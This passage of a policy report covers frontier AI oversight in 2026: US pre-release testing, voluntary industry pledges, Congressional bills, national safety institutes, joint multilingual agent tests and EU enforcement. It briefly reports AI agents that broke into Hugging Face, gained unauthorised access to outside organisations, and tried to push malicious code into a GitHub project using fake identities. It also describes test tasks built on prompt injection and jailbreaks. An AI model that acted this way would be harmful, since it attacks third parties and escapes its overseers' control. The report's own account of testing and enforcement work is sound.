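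The order gives the decisive judgement to the NSA and lists the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, among several officials to consult. It does not mention the Commerce Department's testing centre. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the centre takes part in the administration's pre-release testing. But the centre's own mandate covers unclassified evaluations, and the test that determines whether a model falls under the scheme is secret.

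On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalised the framework and would discuss it with companies the next day. The official did not describe its contents, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News. A company that has seen it may know what the government expects, but outsiders cannot check whether officials follow their own rules or treat competitors equally.

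### Voluntary in law, less so in practice

The order rules out using its testing section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can decline to take part without breaching it. Two law firms doubted from the start that this would be enough to keep testing voluntary. Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the classified benchmarks and the review period as substantial new machinery. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use the timing of its reviews to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions.

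Within weeks, CNBC reported that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, as *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) recounts. Anthropic had been using Glasswing to choose which organisations could use its Mythos cybersecurity model, and Daybreak was a similar programme. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two unnamed sources described the administration as dictating access.

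The sources are anonymous, but later events support their account. In September, Anthropic withheld a model from the British institute after an informal request from the White House. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a bill requiring a licence for each release would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing.

The arrangement is formally voluntary, since no published rule obliges a company to submit a model and there is no penalty for refusing. But a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government has much less choice, because the government can disrupt its business in other ways, as when it reportedly stopped Anthropic from releasing models to foreigners. Informal pressure can work faster than a statute, but a company cannot easily appeal against a request, and the public may never learn that officials made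 one.

### The accord, the SI Force and the auditors

On the day he changed the government's word for AI, Trump also met the heads of the main AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how far the models act as intended), and to give the relevant staff enough authority to prevent hacking. They also accepted independent audits and review by a board committee. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the parties announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

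Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force of senior officials with no testing laboratory of its own. Trump gave it the job of coordinating the federal government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Trump also named him his AI "czar".

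The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials from the SI Force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the timetable. By 31 December 2026 each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

The companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House says they will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into Hugging Face.

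A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges are also voluntary, and by November the administration had not explained how it would check whether companies kept them. The auditors may still be useful, because an outsider with good access could find faults that a short government test would miss. How much they achieve will depend on what the companies let them see and whether anyone else reads the results.

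### Moving the testers closer to the president

In October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. According to Reuters' summary of the story, they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross's office reportedly made the request that kept new models from the British institute. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre about six months earlier.

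By 8 November the Associated Press was describing a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The centre remains part of the Commerce Department, so the change is in who directs its staff.

Critics fear that the White House will politicise judgements on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, or soften findings that would embarrass the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. The article also compares AI with cars. The government crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards, so buyers do not have to rely on the manufacturer or an official's summary.

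The administration defends the move mainly on grounds of coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. This argument has some merit, because the June order divides frontier testing among the NSA, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and others, and a $10 million unit inside a standards agency has little influence among them. Some observers think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

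The other argument is security, which officials gave as the reason for withholding models from Britain. Security is also a reason to keep some test results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help an attacker.

Coordination is a good reason to move officials, but it does not explain why the centre stopped publishing. Security is at most part of the reason, since the British institute published success rates, running times and costs for GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the institute's hardest range. The October plan did not cause the halt, which had begun by August, although Kratsios and Cairncross may already have been helping to run the centre by then.

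The centre has never had a court's independence, because it has always belonged to a department whose head serves at the president's pleasure. One director had already lost the job within days. The move matters more because the White House now has such a large stake in the results. It negotiated the accord, promotes American AI abroad and reportedly decides who may use the newest models. A finding that one of those models was dangerous would reflect badly on all these policies. If the centre published its results, outsiders could judge whether that pressure had affected them.

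### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would replace informal arrangements with statutory powers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up an evaluation system, and would let the government block dangerous models. The table draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test | Who could block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
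| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, because every release would need its approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government, through the new regulator, but without binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. The testing centre could limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" and require meaningful human oversight of development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

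The draft's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The British institute's hardest cyber test was already out of date when it was first used, so the tests a regulator designs under this law could easily be out of date from the start too.

None of the bills would fully resolve the complaint about independence, because all three put the regulator in a department that answers to the president. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would have outside verifiers do the testing. If developers choose and pay those verifiers, as companies do with financial auditors, the verifiers could depend on them for future contracts. Government evaluators would avoid that dependence but could face pressure from their superiors. Requiring the results to be published would help under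 either model.

All three bills are unlikely to become law. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and just one of them is a Republican. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and could veto a bill.

### State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have already passed AI laws. These focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Broadly, developers of the most powerful models must disclose how they manage serious risks, keep their safety commitments and report serious incidents to the authorities. The institute considers this the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements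 its law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. The administration has wanted to override state AI laws, but its June order did not mention them, and all three bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

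## Institutes in Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Australia and Germany

Most governments have no leading AI developer in their jurisdiction and little to offer one in return for access to an unreleased model. Seven countries in this position have still set up AI safety institutes. Institute staff can download open-weight models, test how AI behaves in local languages and pay academics to study particular risks. They can also advise ministers who would otherwise rely on developers and foreign governments. None of the seven institutes can compel a developer to hand over a model.

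| Country | Start | Host | Money and staff | Legal basis | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Funded through the agency | Government decision | Guides to safety evaluation and red teaming |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the centre, from 2022 | Government decision | Led a joint test of AI agents |
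| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | Government decision | Guidance on reporting evaluations |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | About 30 staff planned at launch | AI Basic Act | Experiments on model size and safety |
| India | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Funded through the mission | Government decision | Grants for research on deepfake detection |
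| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million | Government decision | Tests in Mandarin, by government researchers before the institute opened |
| Germany | June 2026 | Two federal agencies, for now | Long-term plans undecided | National Security Council decision | Working contacts with the French and British institutes |

The sums are small by British standards. Canada's budget averages C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of the £66 million a year that *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) gives for the British institute. Singapore's S$50 million dates from two years before its centre became a safety institute, so not all of it was for testing AI.

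### Guidance, grants and a statute

Japan put its institute in an agency that already advised businesses on cybersecurity. In its first year, the institute published two non-binding guides, one on what a safety evaluation should cover and one on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Such guidance is most useful to a company that builds a product on a model it bought, because it knows its own customers but may never have tested an AI system.

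Singapore's institute works on a similar problem, which is how to test a model that a bank or hospital uses as part of a larger system, with its own documents, software tools and filters. The institute published a paper on this in July 2026, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The paper advises evaluators to build realistic test environments, to measure how a system reached a result as well as the result itself, and to mark answers with a mix of fixed rules, AI judges and people.

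South Korea's institute is part of a government-funded research laboratory and is the only one of the seven with a basis in a national AI statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. An institute that exists only by ministerial decision can easily lose its purpose when the government changes, as the American centre did. A statute makes that harder, but the institute still has to secure funding and persuade foreign companies to share their models.

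India runs its institute as a hub that funds universities and other research bodies to work on subjects such as deepfake detection and bias. This resembles the Canadian model, but India, unlike Canada, has not joined the international network. Australia helped found the network in November 2024 and took part in joint tests, but did not announce its own institute until a year later.

### Canada: research through existing centres

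Canada launched its AI safety institute on 12 November 2024 (CIFAR, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, 2024). CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a research organisation that also runs the national AI strategy. The safety institute is largely an office in the federal innovation department that handles policy and international work and commissions research.

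It does so in two ways, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. CIFAR awards grants to academics who propose their own projects. The National Research Council, the government's research organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses. It had started 13, on subjects including deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and new benchmarks.

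In June 2025, CIFAR announced ten short-term grants for work on misinformation, aligning models with human values, and real-world safety. Two longer projects followed in November, one on synthetic content that enters the justice system, for example as evidence, and the other on AI models that treat speakers of minority dialects worse. CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*), about a quarter of the institute's average annual budget.

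Canada has some of the world's best-known AI research centres, so paying them is quicker and probably cheaper than recruiting a rival team. But academic grants take months to award, and the resulting papers take longer. To find out within days whether a newly released model is dangerous, the government needs its own testers and access to models.

Canada's access to models is limited, as far as the public record shows. When the institute opened, its mandate included testing models, but an official told The Logic, a Canadian business news site, that the government had not decided whether to seek pre-release assessments. The department's briefing lists only one agreement with a developer, the Canadian company Cohere, covering safety research and testing. Cohere does not make the most capable models, so the agreement would not have helped Canada examine Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6.2 Astra.

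Canada's institute published its first blog post on 8 July 2026, 20 months after its launch. The post argues that evaluators should state the purpose and method of a test as openly as possible, but withhold details that could help an attacker, such as test questions about biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. The advice is sensible, but Canada has reported few tests of its own.

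### The partnership with Britain

Canada comes closest to frontier testing through its agreement with Britain. The two governments announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024. In July 2025 they added a C$1 million arrangement to fund alignment research, and four Canadian projects have since joined the British-led Alignment Project, each with up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

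They renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026, one day after Britain confirmed that its institute was again evaluating the latest models. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three priorities:

- **Standards:** the countries will develop compatible AI security standards and look for areas where common international ones would help.
- **Information:** they will share more about AI security, using the channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the two countries plus the United States, Australia and New Zealand) for sensitive reports.
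- **Technical work:** they will hold regular exchanges on new capabilities, emerging risks and test methods, and will "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The published text does not guarantee Canada access to any model. The main benefit is probably that Canadian officials will learn what British testers have found, and sooner. Canada would therefore be affected by any interruption in Britain's own access, such as the one in September.

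### Germany: an institute without a settled form

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute, more than two years after the government endorsed an international statement supporting such institutes. The AI model Claude Mythos had made the decision urgent. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes a public debate about whether attackers could use the model against German banks. The government could not check this itself at first because it lacked access to Mythos, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*.

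Germany's institute, DE-AISI, began as a "virtual" body made up of staff from two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, such as protection against cyberattacks. The Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecoms and energy and now helps to enforce the EU's AI Act, covers safety. The staff were at work by early August. The government formally announced the institute on 31 August and based it in Berlin, but almost everything else about its future is undecided.

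**Scope.** The council's decision mainly concerned cybersecurity, but the government has since said that the institute will take on more subjects in a second phase, including the opportunities of AI as well as its risks. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to study only serious threats from frontier models. According to Wählisch, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence also want it to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and policing. Pralle and colleagues favour a focus on security that includes biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control. They would also let the institute examine specialised systems, such as models trained on genomes that might help someone design a pathogen. A narrower mandate seems better for a new institute with few staff, since other German authorities already deal with employment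 and data protection.

German law generally forbids publicly funded bodies to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. Frontier AI researchers can earn far more at a company, so Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) calls for a statutory exemption. Proposals for the institute's annual budget start at €60 million, and at least one is for €75 million or more, but this funding alone would not solve the recruitment problem if the institute could not offer competitive salaries.

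Pralle and colleagues suggest setting up Germany's institute as a limited company wholly owned by the federal government. Their precedent is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. A 2023 law specific to SPRIND lets it decide for itself to pay above the usual scale when it has compelling reasons, and carry 30 per cent of its annual federal funding into later years. An evaluator might need that freedom if a new model makes its plans obsolete partway through a budget year. However, these freedoms come from SPRIND's law, not its company status, so Germany would have to pass a similar law for the institute.

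Berlin is the German institute's seat only for the first phase. Saarbrücken and Munich campaigned for the institute, and Darmstadt and Dresden had supporters in parliament. The Saarland offered to pay the rent for a time and intends to try again. German governments have long spread federal institutions around the country, but an institute that briefs ministers at short notice, sometimes with classified material, has good reason to stay near them.

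The German government told parliament that it had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) summarised the government's answer on 27 October.

### What a German finding would lead to

The choice of founding agencies creates a problem that will last longer than the argument over cities. Ministers say that DE-AISI will not regulate anyone, but both agencies that supply its staff have enforcement powers. A developer might fear that BNetzA would use information shared with the testers in confidence to ask the European Commission to act under the AI Act. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute give the two agencies only general findings, without confidential information about particular developers.

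Wählisch has the opposite worry, that the institute could produce impressive research that changes nothing if nobody has to act on a serious finding. Germany should therefore decide in advance which authority can demand corrections and when to inform the public. A strict barrier between testers and regulators would reassure companies, but it would keep the most important results from the people with the power to respond. One compromise would be to keep routine results confidential and define a few emergencies in which the institute must alert the authorities. Developers would then at least know the terms before agreeing to share a model.

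Testing also carries risks. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. The institute found the problem itself, disclosed it and changed its procedures. Even the British institute made this mistake, so Germany's core team, on loan from two agencies, will need strict limits on what its test agents can reach.

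### The international network

Small institutes can share some of this work through an international network, which governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and launched in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU takes part through its AI Office, which, unlike the other members' institutes, has powers over developers. Germany has its own institute but is not a separate member, though joint statements with Britain and France suggest it will join.

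In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to a new focus on the science of testing and said that Britain would coordinate the group. The new name dropped the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had removed from their own names earlier that year. It suits the group because members can agree more easily on how to measure a model than on what to do about the results.

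Members meet, publish research agendas and guidance, and run joint tests. They do not pool their access to unreleased models or issue joint verdicts on them. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, they presented their first guide to good practice, which is for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep useful logs.

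The network has published three joint tests. The American institute was one of three leaders of the first, in 2024, but the United States is not listed as a participant in either of the later two. Singapore and Britain led one of those, the most ambitious test so far.

### Testing agents in nine languages

The third joint test, from 2025, examined AI agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out a task. Britain led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's part. The languages tested were English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

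The participants chose 156 tasks, mostly from public English benchmarks, and translated them into the other eight languages, along with more than 130 simulated tools. In some tasks the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as another person's chat history. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money elsewhere. In a third group the danger came from a detail of the task, such as a password in one of the tweets the agent had to post.

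Singapore tested two unnamed models as agents, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). Two other models and people who knew the language judged each attempt, and the human marks determined the results.

Model A passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and Model B about 23 per cent. Model A's rate ranged from roughly 33 to 57 per cent depending on the language. Pass rates were slightly higher in English than in the other languages overall, but not for Model B and not for every kind of task.

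These rates are low, but an agent could fail a task without doing any harm. It failed if it refused an innocent request or, in tasks where the danger lay in the details, if it could not use the tools. Such breakdowns affected around 30 per cent of the innocent tasks in English. The scores therefore reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour, and a more capable agent could pass more of the innocent tasks while also completing more of the harmful ones.

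Differences between languages are also hard to interpret. With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate near 46 per cent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Chance alone does not explain Model A's whole range across languages, but different people marked each language, and some translations broke the tools. Seah and colleagues therefore present the exercise as a way to learn how to test agents, not as a ranking of languages or models.

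The clearest lesson was that the AI judges often disagreed with the human markers. One disagreed on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. When they disagreed, the AI judges were usually too lenient. In one case a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An evaluator who used AI judges to save money would therefore get the least reliable results in the languages where human markers may be hardest to find.

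Agents sometimes recognised that the tools were fake. One produced a false identity for an official application while warning that such "simulations" should be used responsibly, so the result may not show what the agent would do with real tools. Seah and colleagues recommend using more realistic tools, agreeing beforehand on how to mark ambiguous tasks, and reading everything the agent did as well as its final answer.

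South Korean researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. Larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones from the same family, although one larger model did worse on fraud. The experiments were useful and inexpensive, and they needed no privileged access.

### Duplication or independent advice?

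An obvious criticism of small institutes is that they repeat what larger ones do better. The British institute has more money and staff, has early versions of the leading models, and publishes results that any government can read. A second team that runs the same cyber test on a weaker version of the same model will rarely add much. Duplication can also occur within a country. Bitkom wants DE-AISI to avoid overlapping with BSI and BNetzA, even though those agencies supply its first staff.

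The joint tests lend this criticism some support. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, checked the published records of all three to see who designed each test and who ran the models. The institutes that led a test always ran it and built the tools for analysing the results. Canada and Kenya had no documented role in running a model in any of the tests, so neither gained documented practice in running one for itself. Canada's staff translated, marked and analysed answers, and Kenya's also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, which Singapore then ran. The records do not show whether Canada and Kenya chose this division of labour.

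Local knowledge matters because some test results can't be predicted from English alone. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second joint test, which covered two models in ten languages, including English. Safeguards were slightly weaker overall in the other languages, and much weaker against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaks. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages.

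Canada's staff marked the Cantonese answers and found problems that a translator might have missed. The translation software repeatedly switched to Mandarin. One question was meant to get the model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer was harmless there. Testers need to know the law and customs of both countries to notice when a test that is correct in one is meaningless in the other.

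That case for local institutes is stronger than their record so far. Most of the test tasks began as English benchmarks, and the lead institute's scoring tools did worst in the languages whose speakers had the least say over those tools. National membership also doesn't guarantee that the network covers the right languages. The network tested Telugu and Hindi, two of India's largest languages, without an Indian institute. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead part of an exercise and have direct access to the models, so that participants who served as translators could evaluate the models themselves.

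The other argument for a national institute is that it can give its government independent advice. During the dispute of September 2026, a government that relied on British results would have lost them for as long as the British testers lacked the model. But a Canadian or German institute could not have filled the gap, because the companies and the restriction were both American. Independence is much more realistic for open-weight models. When a Chinese company releases one, German or Korean staff can download it, test it on the tasks that concern them and repeat the test after each update, provided they have enough computing power. They can also tell a minister how far to trust a developer's own safety claims.

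A French institute paper for the July 2026 meeting offers a useful rule for choosing among these jobs. It advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision a test would inform and which results would change that decision, and to run light tests before deeper ones. By that standard, a small institute would usually do better to test how a chatbot that a ministry is about to buy performs in Korean or Kiswahili than to repeat a British cyber test on a model its government cannot block.

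## The European Union: binding powers over models, platforms and personal data

The European Union can compel a developer to hand over a model, which none of the seven national institutes can do. This power belongs to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The EU also has binding laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), and on personal data, the GDPR. All three laws apply in 27 countries and to foreign companies that serve people there. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening parts of the AI Act and the GDPR, when some of the AI Act had not yet taken effect.

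### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act became law in August 2024. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI. It bans a few, such as exploiting a child's vulnerability to cause serious harm, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as sifting job applications. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products.

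Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required a company that puts such a model on the EU market to keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. For models put on the market before that date, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could seriously affect health, safety, security or rights across the EU.

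The law presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. Researchers estimate the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on the same data takes 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is well over it.

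A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts. But it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computation, so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, or change the threshold. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

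Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against theft and attack.

A code of practice from July 2025 turns these duties into procedures, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies. Under the safety chapter, a developer gives the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by release. This covers evidence of safety and incident reporting, two of the gaps British MPs identified in their own law. However, the developer does not need the AI Office's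 approval to launch.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained four powers, which Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, lists by article. The table shows these powers and what the Commission was publicly known to have done with each by 5 December.

| Power | Article | Known use |
|---|---|---|
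| Demand documents and information | 91 | First requests on 24 August |
| Evaluate a model and obtain access to it | 92 | None |
| Require a company to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | None, though a spokesman raised the possibility in September |
| Fine a company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 101 | None |

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it has obtained is insufficient. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. A company that refuses access can face a fine, a sanction the British institute does not have.

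Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the first requests three weeks after the powers took effect, and describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Many had published only a thin summary of their training data, or none.

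Virkkunen did not at first name the companies that received the security questions, but by October she had disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among those under scrutiny. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an Anthropic model's "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

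Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had taken a harder line in September, telling reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the AI Office could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, although the decision might slip to January (Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). These would be the first formal cases under the rules for general-purpose models.

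### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The disagreement is probably over Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If the model was unreleased, OpenAI could argue that the Act did not yet apply.

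The Commission has two plausible replies. The first is that the Act's preamble and the code of practice both call for developers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. The second is that the exclusion is meant to leave researchers free to experiment, and it is hard to extend that purpose to an attack on another company's servers. Neither reply is certain to persuade a court. If the Commission loses, the Act will not cover the models that companies use internally, which testing shortly before release also misses.

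The Act also gives the Commission a strong position only once a company wants European customers. A model that is not available in the EU is largely outside the AI Office's powers, so the White House's request in September could have kept Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 from European testers as well as British ones.

The AI Office is also short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the British institute has over 100 technical staff. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These channels may matter as much as the testing. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

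National authorities enforce most of the rules on particular uses of AI, and they are further behind. Yicai reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

### How the Digital Services Act protects minors

The AI Act does little to regulate children's conversations with chatbots. Since August 2026 it has required chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI, and its ban on manipulation could cover extreme cases. For children's safety online, the EU has relied mainly on the Digital Services Act (DSA).

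Article 28 of the DSA requires online platforms that minors can use to ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security". It exempts small companies. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to comply, for instance by making children's accounts private by default and switching off features that encourage excessive use. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create, including risks to minors. The AI Act uses the same term, but in the DSA it refers to a service's effects on society, whatever technology the service uses.

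The Commission supervises these very large services itself. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists several cases about children. The Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok's design is addictive, that Meta does too little to keep under-13s off Instagram and Facebook, and that four pornography sites fail to protect minors. It has also opened proceedings against Snapchat. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer, so none of these cases had yet established a breach. The Commission has used the DSA far more than its powers over AI models, but DSA enforcement is slow.

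Most chatbots fall outside Article 28 for much the same reason that they fall outside Britain's Online Safety Act. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores what its users provide and spreads it to the public. A conversation with a company's own chatbot is private, and the company's model writes half of it. The duty would also not cover the app in the opening example, which encouraged a 14-year-old to hurt herself.

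### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission brought the largest chatbot, ChatGPT, under the Digital Services Act by designating it a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's risks, including those to minors and to users' mental well-being. It must also undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

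It is unsettled how far the designation reaches into ordinary conversation, because it rests on ChatGPT's search function and ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess. That reading seems fair, since the same model produces both kinds of answer on the same screen. If the Commission adopts it, OpenAI will have to assess the risks of, for example, a lonely teenager talking to ChatGPT every night. If not, the duty will cover a question about self-harm that triggers a web search but not the same question answered from the model's training.

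The Commission had reason not to call ChatGPT a platform. Companies that host other people's material are generally not liable for illegal content they do not know about. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that the platform label would have brought this protection. OpenAI could then have claimed it for text its own model wrote.

A small companion app with no search function remains outside all of this.

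### The KIDS Act: chatbots, minimum ages and age checks
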